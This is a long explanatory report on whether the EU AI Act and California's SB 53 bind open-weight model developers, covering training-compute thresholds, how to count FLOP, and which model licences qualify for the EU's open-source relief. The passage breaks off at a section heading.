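# Open-weight model releases under the EU AI Act and California's SB 53

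## Open weights, the two laws and the claim that they bind only closed developers

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Z.ai in China, Mistral in France, and Meta and Amazon in the United States have all released such models. OpenAI and Anthropic keep their strongest models closed, running them on their own or their partners' servers and selling access. Two laws, the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53, now place safety and transparency duties on companies that develop the most capable models. Whether these duties fall only on closed developers, as people often suppose, depends on the wording of the laws, how much computing went into each model, and what a regulator can do to a company that has already released its model's weights.

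### What a developer gives up when it releases weights

A trained language model is a very large file of numbers called weights, which *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes as the parameters that define how the model behaves. The developer sets them during training by running the model over enormous amounts of data and repeatedly making small adjustments to the numbers until the outputs improve. Kimi K3, which Moonshot launched in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Nathan Lambert's *Kimi K3* in Interconnects. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model and continue training it without asking the developer.

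The weights of a closed model stay on machines that the developer or its partner runs. Customers send requests to those machines and get answers back through an app or an API, the channel by which one program calls on another. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) lists what the operator can see: new accounts, payment signals, the use of proxies and patterns in the queries. The operator can close an account, put a filter in front of the model or replace the model overnight with a corrected version, which every customer then gets whether they want it or not. It can also withdraw the model altogether. When the US government restricted non-Americans' access to Anthropic's model Fable in 2026, Anthropic blocked access for everyone. It had decided that nothing less would comply, according to The Economist's *America should not imprison frontier AI*.

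This control is imperfect. Stout cites Anthropic's disclosure that three Chinese laboratories collected more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Still, Anthropic could count those exchanges only because they ran through its own service.

A developer that publishes the weights loses nearly all of this control. It cannot see who runs the copies or what they use them for. It can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to switch to it. Özcan and colleagues say there is "no undo button" because people can copy and pass on the weights indefinitely.

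Open release weakens safeguards most. A user can get round a model's refusals with clever prompts (jailbreaking) or train them out with a modest amount of new data (fine-tuning). MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, concedes that stripping an open model's safety controls sometimes takes only minutes, but adds that fine-tuning can remove them from closed models as well. His second point is fair, but it omits that the operator of a closed service can cut off the user who did it. Özcan and colleagues also cite research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training while fine-tuning it, and standard evaluations often missed the change.

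Some open models have few safeguards to begin with. The safety nonprofit SaferAI gave Z.ai's GLM-5.2 a series of offensive-cyber and dual-use-biology tasks, and the model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

The developer still controls everything that comes before release. It chooses the training data, tests the model, writes the documentation and decides whether to publish at all. Often it also sells access to the same model through a service, where it has the full set of controls. The labels "open" and "closed" can be loose. Kimi K3.1 Pro arrived on Moonshot's API on 23 October 2026, with the weights promised by 4 November (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). For those twelve days it was a closed model for the purposes of this section. Meta offered Muse Spark 1.1 only as a service, then announced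 that it would publish the weights of version 1.2. "Closed developer" is therefore shorthand, since a company's approach can change from one model to the next.

### Open-weight and open-source

The press uses "open-weight" and "open-source" interchangeably, which is a mistake when discussing these laws. Open-source software comes with its source code and a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute it. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has published a definition for AI that keeps to the same standards. Most "open" AI releases fall well short of it. Developers release the weights but withhold the training data and often much of the code, so outsiders can use and alter the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch.

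Licences also differ. Meta's terms for its open-weight models prohibited military use, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used the models anyway. Özcan and colleagues conclude from this that the technical availability of weights is a more pressing concern for governance than their licence. That seems right as a point about risk, because the weights work the same whatever the licence forbids.

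The EU Act, however, makes its partial relief depend on the licence. The relief covers only models released under a free and open-source licence, meaning one that lets anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model. Many open-weight licences are more restrictive, so a developer can publish its weights for anyone to download and still get no relief.

### The two laws

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted it in 2024. Much of it regulates how AI is used. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine banned practices, including social scoring, and a class of high-risk applications, such as exam scoring. Separate rules cover general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and serve as a component in many systems.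 These rules apply to the provider, meaning whoever develops a model (or has it developed) and places it on the EU market under its own name. Providers of systemic-risk models, the most capable group, have heavier duties. The model rules began to apply in August 2025, shortly after the release of a voluntary Code of Practice that providers can use to show they comply. The Commission, acting through its AI Office, gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026.

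SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is narrower. State senator Scott Wiener wrote it, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* calls it the first state statute aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of frontier AI. Its requirements took effect on 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026). It applies to frontier developers, meaning those who have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than a set amount of computing power. Large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had over $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year, have additional duties. The duties are mostly to publish and report. Frontier developers must publish a transparency report with each new model and notify the state of serious safety incidents,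 and the large ones must also publish an account of how they manage catastrophic risk. The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation.

Both laws identify the top models largely by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The EU Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP, while California's threshold is ten times higher, at 10^26. Running 10,000 chips that each complete a million billion useful operations a second would reach the European threshold in about twelve days and the Californian one in just under four months.

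Legislators favor compute thresholds because a developer can estimate compute before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. Compute is still only a proxy for danger. Carnegie Endowment (2025) pointed out in an analysis of the Californian law that a model below the threshold is not necessarily safe.

### Why open weights matter to such laws

Some of these duties apply before release, and a company about to publish its weights can test a model and document the results as well as any other developer. Others, such as reporting serious incidents, apply once the model is in use, when a developer that can't observe the copies has much less information. Özcan and colleagues read the EU's Code of Practice as accepting that open models are difficult to monitor after release and relying instead on safeguards before release, documentation and warnings to downstream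 users.

The larger reason is that open models are not far behind closed ones. If they trailed by five years, a law that didn't cover them would leave out little of importance. In a 2024 report, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration found that what closed models can do now is a good indicator of what open-weight models may do later. The length of that lag can now be measured.

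*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far open-weight models trail closed ones on a common scale of benchmark scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. It takes an open model's score and finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model had matched it. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

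These figures change even when no one releases anything. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November, and it grew by a day each day after that. The lag would have been 52 days if counted from the day Moonshot first sold access to the model. Raschka also notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which would make the true lag longer.

In cybersecurity the gap looks wider. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by the research group Epoch AI in October 2026, put the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind the closed frontier. It came out before Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights did, so timing may explain some of the difference from Raschka's three months. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two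 earlier open models and found a lag of four to seven months, compared with six to ten through most of 2025. The exact figures don't deserve much weight, but they agree well enough to show that the lag is a matter of months.

If the two laws bound only closed developers, any precautions they secured for a new closed model would be in place for perhaps three to seven months before a developer under no such duty made a model of similar ability available to everyone. Interconnects treats that interval as a natural buffer in which society can prepare. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, also sees an opportunity for defenders, but observes that early access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos model went to companies such as Amazon, Apple and Nvidia, which were already large enough to be included.

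Stout draws a different conclusion from the same facts, arguing that if open models are this close and nobody can recall them, policy should focus on the firms that provide access to models, because those firms can observe use and stop abuse. This is a proposal for what the law should cover and does not establish what it covers now.

### The claim and its three readings

It is hard to find anyone who defends the whole claim under their own name, though parts of it are easy to find. Lawfare's explanation of SB 53 described the law's subject as frontier models "developed largely behind closed doors by a handful of private labs". That was a reasonable description of the industry, but a reader could easily mistake it for the law's scope. The claim also fits the Trump administration's voluntary safety review of new models, which apparently leaves out open-weight ones, as MacCarthy reports and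 deplores. That review is a separate federal scheme, and its exclusion of open-weight models has no bearing on the EU Act or SB 53.

Taken apart, the claim could be an answer to any of three questions:

1. Does the text of the law exempt open weights?
2. Do the thresholds catch any open-weight model that actually exists?
3. Can anyone enforce the duties against those who release such models?

The EU Act partially exempts open-weight models released under a qualifying licence, unless they are systemic-risk models. SB 53 has no open-weight exemption. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the enacted text, which defines "deploy" to include making a frontier model available to outsiders for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". Publishing weights for download clearly fits that definition.

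A law with no exemption for open-weight models may still cover none of them if they all fall below its threshold. The best support for this version of the claim is the Carnegie Endowment's analysis from October 2025. At the time, outside analysts put only a few models above California's threshold, including some from OpenAI and xAI, and DeepSeek's latest models fell below it. A single large enough training run by a developer that publishes its weights would make the claim false without any change to the law, and open-weight models have grown a good deal since the analysis.

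The claim's most committed supporters argue from enforcement. Lambert writes that open models will go on crossing capability thresholds "regardless of legality". The AI reporter Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes, says that a US ban would stop only legitimate companies and researchers, since published weights spread around the world in minutes. Both are talking about whether the law can stop a file from spreading, and they may well be right that it can't. MacCarthy replies that most people get weights from platforms such as Hugging Face or run them on large cloud services, and that US law can reach both.

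The duties in these two laws fall mainly on the developer, who is easier to find than a copied file. California can sue a company that failed to publish its transparency report without recalling any downloads, but it needs jurisdiction over the company and a practical way to collect any penalty. MacCarthy places the difficulty there, with companies and facilities outside the country. A foreign laboratory that kept its weights private would pose much the same problem.

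The three readings can give different answers for the same company. In October 2025 it was probably correct to say that SB 53 would not bind DeepSeek, because of the amount of computing used to train its models. Anyone could download the models, but that did not affect whether the law applied.

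## Counting training compute against the two thresholds

Under either law, the first step is to estimate how many operations went into training a model and compare the total with the threshold, which is 10^25 for the EU and 10^26 for California. If the developer has published the model's size and the amount of text it trained on, anyone can make a rough estimate with one line of arithmetic. DeepSeek probably fell outside SB 53 in 2025 because its total was below California's threshold.

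### The formula

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens, the word fragments into which developers split the training text. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Running the token through the model takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and then working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations. Text used twice in training counts twice.

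Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from 2024, on 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying its 405 billion parameters by the number of tokens and then by six gives about 3.8 × 10^25 floating-point operations, nearly four times the EU threshold and a little over a third of California's. Epoch AI's database of training runs has the same figure.

Many newer models are mixtures of experts, whose weights are divided into blocks, and each token passes through only a few of these blocks. For these models, N should be the number of active parameters, the ones that process a given token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. That gives about 3.3 × 10^24, a third of the EU threshold and a thirtieth of California's. Using all 671 billion parameters in the formula would give 6 × 10^25 and wrongly put the model over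 the EU threshold.

A model with 37 billion active parameters would need about 45 trillion tokens to reach 10^25, three times what DeepSeek used, and about 450 trillion to reach 10^26.

| Model | Active parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | EU line (10^25) | California line (10^26) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | over | under |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | under | under |
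| Same active size, more text | 37 billion | 45 trillion | 1.0 × 10^25 | at the line | under |
| Same active size, far more text | 37 billion | 450 trillion | 1.0 × 10^26 | over | at the line |
| A typical 70-billion model | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | under | under |

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) also give the formula in an annex, but only for "dense" models, which use all their parameters on every token. The annex has no explicit rule for mixtures of experts. However, its general method multiplies the number of passes through the model by the operations in each pass, which leads to the active parameter count.

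A developer can also calculate training compute from its hardware records by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, each chip's peak speed and the share of that peak they achieved. One of the Commission's examples is a model that took 370,000 chip-hours to train on Nvidia H100s. At half of peak speed, that comes to about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. On the same assumptions, a model would reach the EU threshold after about 5.6 million chip-hours and the Californian one after about 56 million.

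### What goes into the total

Six times N times D covers the main training run. Both laws count more than that, and they don't count the same things.

The AI Act refers to the cumulative compute used for training, which, according to one of its recitals, includes pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The Commission's guidelines turn this into a general rule that providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. The guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them.

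Synthetic data is training data generated by a model. Unless the data is publicly accessible, the provider has to count the compute used to generate it, including the compute for any data it discarded. For example, a provider that generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten has to count the compute for all 100.

Counting the compute used to generate synthetic training data can put a model over a threshold. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, because the model isn't learning during generation. Suppose the developer of a model like DeepSeek-V3 had a dense 400-billion-parameter model generate 10 trillion tokens and kept a tenth of them. Generating them all would take 8 × 10^24 FLOP, more than twice the compute of the training run. The total would be 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the EU threshold, although an estimate from the model's published size and token count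 would put it well below.

The compute used to train the 400-billion-parameter model itself would not count, because the Commission excludes the training of "parent" models in distillation, where a new model learns from an older one's outputs. A large model used this way therefore adds almost nothing to the new model's total. But if a provider merges existing weights into its new model, or starts training from them, all the compute used to produce those weights counts.

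Providers can also leave out the compute used for safety tests, failed experiments and training auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score outputs during later training.

Outsiders usually lack the information to apply these rules. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the documentation of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face and found that developers rarely disclose in any standard form which other models supplied synthetic data or served as teachers. An outsider's calculation from model size and training tokens is therefore best treated as a minimum for the EU total.

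The Commission lets providers choose their own method if they document their assumptions and the estimate is, in their best judgement, accurate to within 30%. A model reported at 8 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore have used slightly more than 10^25. The provider should make its estimate before the main training run begins and notify the Commission within two weeks if it expects to cross the threshold. Otherwise, it must keep tracking the total, because any further training it does counts towards the same model, even after release.

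A model below 10^25 can still come under the Act's ordinary rules for general-purpose models. The Commission's indicative threshold for those rules is 10^23, for models that can generate language, or images or video from text. Only compute used directly to update the parameters counts toward this lower threshold. DeepSeek-V3 exceeds it by a factor of more than thirty. The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 as posing systemic risk.

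In the text that AGORA reproduces, California's rule counts compute from the original training run and from "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for successes, now accounts for much of what models can do, so excluding it would have left a large gap in the count.

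SB 53 has no rule for synthetic data, distillation or merged weights, and no margin of error. A developer close to 10^26 operations would have to decide for itself whether generating synthetic data is part of a "training run", and the wording seems to allow either answer. The statute covers both integer and floating-point operations, and the Commission counts every operation equally regardless of numerical precision, so developers can't lower their totals by training at lower precision.

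Neither law counts the compute a model uses to answer questions after training. Compute that someone else uses to retrain a released model is a separate matter.

### Two mistakes that circulate

*欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026), an article about the EU Act on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, equates 10^25 FLOP with roughly 70 billion parameters or more. It concludes that frontier Chinese models of that size have the full systemic-risk duties whether or not they are open.

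A 70-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens uses 6.3 × 10^24 floating-point operations, which is below the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25. It would need about 24 trillion tokens to reach 10^25. Epoch AI also lists real models of this size below the threshold, with Llama-3 70B just under 10^25 and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B at 7.9 × 10^24.

Size alone can also mislead in the other direction. One of the Commission's examples is a model with 600 million parameters that used 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens. Another has 3.8 billion parameters but used 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, because it was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. Only the smaller model exceeds the 10^23 line. The rule is even less useful for mixtures of experts, since it doesn't specify which parameter count to use. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights alone don't show whether it exceeds either threshold.

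Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* makes the other mistake, claiming that no current foundation model meets the 10^26 threshold and that the threshold is "several orders of magnitude" above current training runs. If that were true, SB 53 would bind no developer on the basis of its current models, open or closed.

Epoch AI's estimates contradict the Brookings article. They put the training compute of xAI's Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, above California's threshold, and xAI released that model in February 2025, seven months before Newsom signed the bill. Even in 2023, the threshold wasn't orders of magnitude away. Epoch estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released that year, used 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about a fifth of the threshold. The article's claim also conflicts with its own estimate that five to eight companies currently fall under the law. Whatever its revenue, a company is covered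 only if it has trained, or is training, a model above the threshold.

### How many models are over each line

The newest list that names individual models is Epoch AI's, and it ends in mid-2025. It includes 33 models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, plus 22 that Epoch thinks are probably below that threshold but can't rule out.

Epoch doesn't mark which of the 33 models are open-weight, but developers had released the weights of four by the end of August 2025: Llama 3.1 405B, Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B, Mistral Large 2 and xAI's Grok-2. Only Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, both closed at the time, have estimates above California's threshold of 10^26, and Epoch labels the Claude estimate speculative. Eight of the 33 have no estimate, so others may also have exceeded the threshold.

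By this count, the EU threshold already covered some open-weight models in 2025, but no open-weight model was known to have reached California's. More than a year of releases has followed, so the list can't show whether this is still true.

Two forecasts from spring 2025 suggest how quickly the number of models above the thresholds might grow, though neither can replace a count. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with a low scenario of 10 and a high scenario of 80. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) expected between 103 and 306 models above the EU threshold by the end of 2028.

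The estimates behind any such list vary a lot in quality. When a developer publishes too little, Epoch estimates training compute from benchmark scores. In tests on models whose compute was known, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Qwen-2.5 72B, the method gave 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU threshold and nearly double the true figure, which is below it.

Training compute is easier to check for open-weight models because anyone can count the parameters in a downloaded file, and the developer often publishes the number of training tokens. Outsiders have neither number for most closed models, so the recent disclosure from Anthropic is unusually useful.

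In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, reported that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with under 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates had typically been too high. The forum user backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, relayed a clarification from Anthropic that the figures include reinforcement learning and other later training. Compute used for this later training also counts toward California's threshold.

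"Most" leaves room for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, pointed out that Anthropic's largest models, Fable and Mythos, could still be above 10^26, and guessed that they were. An earlier hint about the smaller models came in March 2025, when Willison (2025) quoted a note in which Anthropic said that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10^26 model.

This makes California's threshold a poor way to separate open models from closed ones. Anthropic is a frontier developer if even one of its models exceeds 10^26 operations, but SB 53 requires a transparency report only for the models above that threshold. By Kaplan's figures, the law didn't require a report for most of the Claude models released in 2026, although they were closed and some were among the most capable in the world.

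### What better training does to a fixed threshold

Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms and a smaller part to extra compute. Developers keep getting the same performance from fewer operations by using cleaner data, better model designs and improved training methods. A threshold fixed in FLOP therefore corresponds to a more capable model every year.

Researchers disagree about how quickly this happens. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) puts many benchmarks on a common scale and estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP when California passed its law would take about 1.7 × 10^25 a year later. It would fall to the EU's threshold of 10^25 after about 15 months. After two years it would take 2.8 × 10^24, which is less than DeepSeek used for V3.

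Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, estimated a much slower rate. They trained small models with the public datasets and published methods of each year from 2019 to 2025, and found a 12-fold gain in efficiency from better data and a 3.7-fold gain from better models. If the two gains multiply, efficiency rose about 44-fold over six years, or a little under twofold a year. At that rate, a tenfold gain would take more than three and a half years. But their runs used at most 10^19 FLOP, a millionth of the EU threshold, and covered only pre-training. Leading laboratories also have methods they don't publish. The rate at the frontier is probably higher, though nothing here shows that it is as high as sixfold a year.

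Even the slow rate is a problem for a compute threshold written into a statute. This matters particularly for open-weight models, because published methods and distillation let a developer with less compute catch up. If a model learns from a stronger model's outputs, the EU's rules don't count the compute used to train the stronger model. A model can then perform close to the frontier while its counted training compute stays well below both thresholds.

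Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest training run it knows of is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 floating-point operations. As runs grow, more models cross a fixed threshold, including some that are no longer near the frontier. Epoch concluded from its forecast that regulators would have to handle a large number of qualifying models or raise their thresholds over time.

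Anthropic instead wants a lower threshold. Co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a 10^26 threshold on its own could miss capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it backed SB 53, and since June 2026 it has proposed 10^25 for models from large developers. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers because he believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals. He also said that Anthropic can't see its rivals' training data, so the comparison is hard to verify.

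On 30 November, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to a 10^25 FLOP cutoff. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument that the cutoff is about 100 times below the roughly 10^27 FLOP of leading models and could burden smaller developers. Kaplan's disclosure four days later weakens the comparison with leading models, since several of them used less than a tenth of the compute Sacks supposed. The concern about smaller developers is more serious, but Anthropic's version applies only to large ones.

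Epoch and Anthropic both describe real faults in a fixed threshold. It catches too many ordinary models as compute gets cheaper and misses too many strong ones as training improves, so raising or lowering it fixes one fault but worsens the other. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using compute as a first filter to select models for closer examination, then updating the number and adding other measures as the technology changes. That still looks right, though finding a second measure that developers can apply before training is harder.

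### Who can move the lines

Without a new Act, the European Commission can use delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation, to adjust the thresholds and to add benchmarks and other indicators that take account of better algorithms or hardware. The Commission also interprets "high-impact capabilities", the Act's underlying test for systemic risk, as a level that rises with the most advanced models. Exceeding the 10^25 figure only creates a presumption that a model has these capabilities.

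California's compute threshold is part of the definition of a frontier model, so changing it takes legislation. The Legislature expected the definition to become outdated. In SB 53's findings, it accepted that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further laws. The bill also requires the state's Department of Technology to review who and what the law covers, including the compute and revenue thresholds, and to recommend any changes to those definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that.

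The Department must consider thresholds used elsewhere and hear from industry, academics, government bodies and the open-source community. It must also consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Compute meets the first two criteria well, but it is hard for outsiders to verify when a model is closed.

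If the Department recommended a threshold of 10^25 and lawmakers adopted it, California's definition would cover a model like Llama 3.1 405B but still not one trained like DeepSeek-V3. The Department can only recommend the change in its report to the Legislature, so the threshold stays at 10^26 until lawmakers amend it.

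## Testing whether a release counts as open source under the EU Act

To qualify for the EU Act's relief from some documentation duties, a developer must publish the model's weights and certain information about it, release it under the right kind of licence, and not charge for it. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP usually gets no relief, however permissive its licence.

To count as open source under Article 53(2) of the Act, a model must have a licence that allows access, use, modification and distribution, and its developer must publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and usage. The July 2026 consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page shows no change to Article 53(2) from the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act.

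The Act does not define "open-source", which leaves the Commission some flexibility, as the law firm Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) points out. The Commission used that flexibility in July 2025, in the same guidelines that explain how to count training compute.

### The four freedoms

If a licence withholds any one of the four rights, the release doesn't qualify.

Access means that anyone interested can obtain the model without paying. The European Commission lets developers verify users for safety reasons, as long as they don't unfairly discriminate, for example by country of origin.

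"Use" means that the developer won't charge for using the model or rely on its intellectual property rights to restrict how people use it. The licence can still require people to credit the developer (attribution). It can also require anyone who passes on the model or a modified version to do so on the same or comparable terms (share-alike).

Modification means anyone can alter the model freely. Distribution means they can pass on the original or their own version, even under proprietary terms if the licence has no share-alike clause. In *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you?*, Slaughter and May interprets the guidelines as accepting licences with or without such a clause.

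The Commission also gives examples of terms that disqualify a licence: limits to research or non-commercial use, bans on redistribution, a requirement to get a further licence once a product has a certain number of users, and a requirement to get a separate commercial licence for particular uses.

Safety restrictions are harder to classify. In one paragraph the Commission allows no restrictions on use except attribution and share-alike requirements, but a few paragraphs later it lets developers restrict uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. These restrictions must be specific, proportionate to the risk and based on objective criteria that don't unfairly target particular users.

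A license that bans using the model to develop biological weapons could presumably still count as open source, but one that bans using it to train competing models presumably couldn't, since that ban protects the developer's business and not the public. A blanket ban on military use, like Meta's, is a less clear case that the guidelines don't resolve.

### What the developer must publish

The developer has to publish the weights and describe the architecture clearly enough for other people to use and modify the model. A developer that published only the weights would fail, even under a qualifying licence. The usage information should cover at least the model's capabilities and limitations, the kinds of input and output it handles, and how to build it into a larger system, including any instructions or tools needed.

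Training data isn't on the list. *Recital 104*, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles, notes that an open licence may reveal little about the data. For that reason, developers of open models must still publish a summary of their training content and have a copyright policy.

### Making money from an open model

The condition against monetisation comes from Recital 103; Article 53(2) doesn't mention it. The recital denies the exemption to anything a developer offers for a price or "otherwise" monetises, including through technical support or other services. Taken literally, this would rule out many companies that publish weights, because they also sell access to the same models.

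The Commission's guidelines are much more lenient. They distinguish services that people need in order to use the model from services they can do without. Dual licensing counts as monetisation if academics use the model for free while businesses, or users above a certain scale, have to pay. So does paid support if the model wouldn't work without it, or if users have to buy it to get access. A developer can sell optional support, extra tools or a premium version with advanced features, as long as the model itself remains free and open.

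Another of the Commission's examples is a model available only on the developer's own platform, where users pay or see advertisements. The example seems redundant, because such a model has no public weights and would fail the test anyway. Kimi K3.1 Pro was such a model until Moonshot released its weights. The guidelines allow developers to sell API access once the weights are out, since anyone who doesn't want to pay can download the model.

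The Commission also treats a release as monetised if people must provide personal data to get or use the model, unless the developer processes the data strictly for the model's security and makes no commercial gain from it. The recital allows data use for compatibility and interoperability as well. A developer that asks for a name and email address before each download should be ready to show how it uses them.

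Transactions between microenterprises are an exception. EU law defines microenterprises as firms with fewer than ten staff and no more than €2 million in annual turnover or assets. Uploading a model to an open repository such as Hugging Face doesn't in itself count as monetisation.

The monetisation test has a weaker legal basis than the licence test. Recitals help courts interpret a law, but neither recitals nor the guidelines are binding on their own. A developer that lost the relief because of a paid service could argue that the Commission had added a condition to Article 53(2). The Commission could point to the word "free" in that article, but in open-source software "free" has traditionally meant freedom to use and change the program, and companies have long sold services around such programs.

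### Reading real licences

The MIT licence is the easiest case. It lets anyone use, copy, modify, distribute and sell the work. Its only condition is that copies keep the copyright and permission notices, which the Commission accepts as attribution.

Apache 2.0 is longer but has the same result. People who redistribute the work must include the licence, keep the existing notices and mark the files they changed, but they can put their own modifications under different terms. The licence also grants patent rights, which end for anyone who sues, claiming that the work infringes a patent. The guidelines don't discuss patent clauses, but this one is so common in open-source software that the Commission would have trouble rejecting it without rejecting much of open source too.

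Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) fails the test because of section 2. A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users in the month before Llama 4's release has no rights under the licence until Meta grants them, which Meta can refuse to do. This condition is almost identical to the Commission's example of a disqualifying user threshold. Very few companies are that large, but the guidelines make no exception for thresholds that few licensees reach. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License* has the same clause.

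Removing section 2 might not be enough to make Llama 4 qualify, because other parts of its licence are also doubtful. Developers who use Llama or its outputs to train a model that they then distribute must put "Llama" at the start of the new model's name, which is more than a simple credit. The licence also incorporates Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, and each restriction in that policy would need to pass the Commission's safety test. One of them excludes people and companies based in the EU from the licence's rights to multimodal models.

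Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025 under what it called a modified MIT licence. The added clause, which ScanCode LicenseDB reproduces, requires commercial products with more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue to prominently display the name "Kimi K2" in their user interface.

The Commission allows attribution requirements but not restrictions triggered by the number of users. Moonshot's requirement for large companies could count as either. Attribution seems the better reading, because these companies don't have to ask Moonshot for permission or pay it, whereas the Commission's example of a forbidden threshold involves an additional licence.

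Open-source specialists were less sure about the clause. Maffulli (2025) raised it in *A new kind of badgeware license?*, a post to an Open Source Initiative mailing list. "Badgeware" is software whose licence makes users display the developer's name or logo. Duan (2025) replied by asking whether the clause would apply to someone who only used Kimi to clean a dataset and then trained their own model on that data. If it did, a company would have to display "Kimi K2" on a product that didn't contain the model, and the clause would look less like attribution.

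For Kimi K3, Moonshot dropped the "modified MIT" name and added a stricter condition. Clause 2 of the Kimi K3 License (2026) applies to companies that run a "Model as a Service" business, meaning that they give others access to a language model to run or fine-tune. If such a company and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over any twelve months, it needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 for any commercial purpose. The threshold covers all of their revenue, so a large cloud company would exceed it even without any revenue from K3. Internal use is exempt, as is use through Moonshot or its certified partners.

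That clause fails the Commission's test because it requires a separate commercial licence for a particular use. If Moonshot charges for that licence, that would probably count as monetisation too. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, credits Moonshot for consistently calling the model "open weight" and not "open source".

| Licence | Does it meet the EU's licence conditions? | Decisive clause |
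|---|---|---|
| MIT | Yes | Keep the copyright and permission notices |
| Apache 2.0 | Yes | Keep the notices and mark changed files |
| Kimi K2 (modified MIT) | Probably | Large products must display "Kimi K2" |
| Kimi K3 | No | Larger model-hosting businesses need a separate agreement |
| Llama 4 | No | Companies with over 700 million monthly users need Meta's permission |

A "yes" means only that the licence qualifies. The developer must also publish the required information and not monetise the model, and the model must not be a systemic-risk model.

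SB 53's requirements do not depend on a model's licence, so a developer that replaced a restrictive licence with MIT might gain relief in the EU but would gain none in California.

### The dispute over the definition

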